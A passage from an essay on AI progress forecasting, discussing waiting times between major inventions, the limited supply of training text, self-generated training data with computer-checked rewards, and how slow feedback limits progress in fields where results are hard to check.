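The weak point is the formula, which assumes a particular distribution of waiting times. It treats the present as a random moment in the gap between two inventions, so that we are as likely to be in the first tenth of the gap as in the last. Another assumption would be that such inventions arrive at random but at a constant average rate. Alexander's list has three gaps in the roughly 60 years from the first neural networks to the transformer, or one every 20 years on average. The chance of another within s years is then

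1 − e^(−s/20),

which reaches 25% after about six years and 50% after about 14.

The wait could be short on either assumption, so this objection doesn't defeat Alexander's main point. A larger problem is that his figures are for the next invention of a given importance, which might not be the one required for AGI. If only one in three such inventions were the right one, the chance of having it would take about 17 years to reach 25% under the constant-rate assumption.

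He also expects that if scaling stops working, companies will need only a few months to find something that works among the proposals they already have. The long neglect of Gallager's error-correcting codes gives some reason to doubt this.

### Text and feedback

The supply of human-written text for training language models is limited. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents this problem as a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic expects high-quality text to run out within a year. Developers usually increase the size of the network and the amount of training text by the same factor, so using ten billion times as much computation would require 100,000 times as much text. The sceptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times as much text as is available, and doubts that reusing text or learning from it more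 efficiently could make up the difference.

The believer replies that models can produce their own training data. If a model solves one problem in a hundred and a computer can check its solutions, developers can reward its successes until it solves ten in a hundred, then ninety, and then move on to harder problems. The sceptic objects that nobody has shown this adds new abilities rather than bringing out those the model already has. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

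The believer has done better since then, at least on tasks that a computer can mark. Progress didn't stop when the sceptic expected the text to run out, and OpenAI's o1-preview and later reasoning models improved greatly at planning, coding and mathematics through training of this kind. But data may still be a large part of the cost of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of text and purpose-made examples. If he is right, some of the gains attributed to clever methods came from better data that companies bought or made.

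Feedback can take a long time when a computer can't check the work. A program that checks a mathematical proof in one second could support 31 million rounds of trial and correction a year, while a project that takes a month allows only 12. A company can run thousands of projects at once and learn more from each round, but it still has to wait a month for the results. Doctors may need years to find out whether a drug helps patients, even if an AI designed it quickly.

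A good simulation can shorten the wait, but people can only build one if they already understand the subject well enough. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields remains slow, partly because tasks differ so much in how easily people can check the results.
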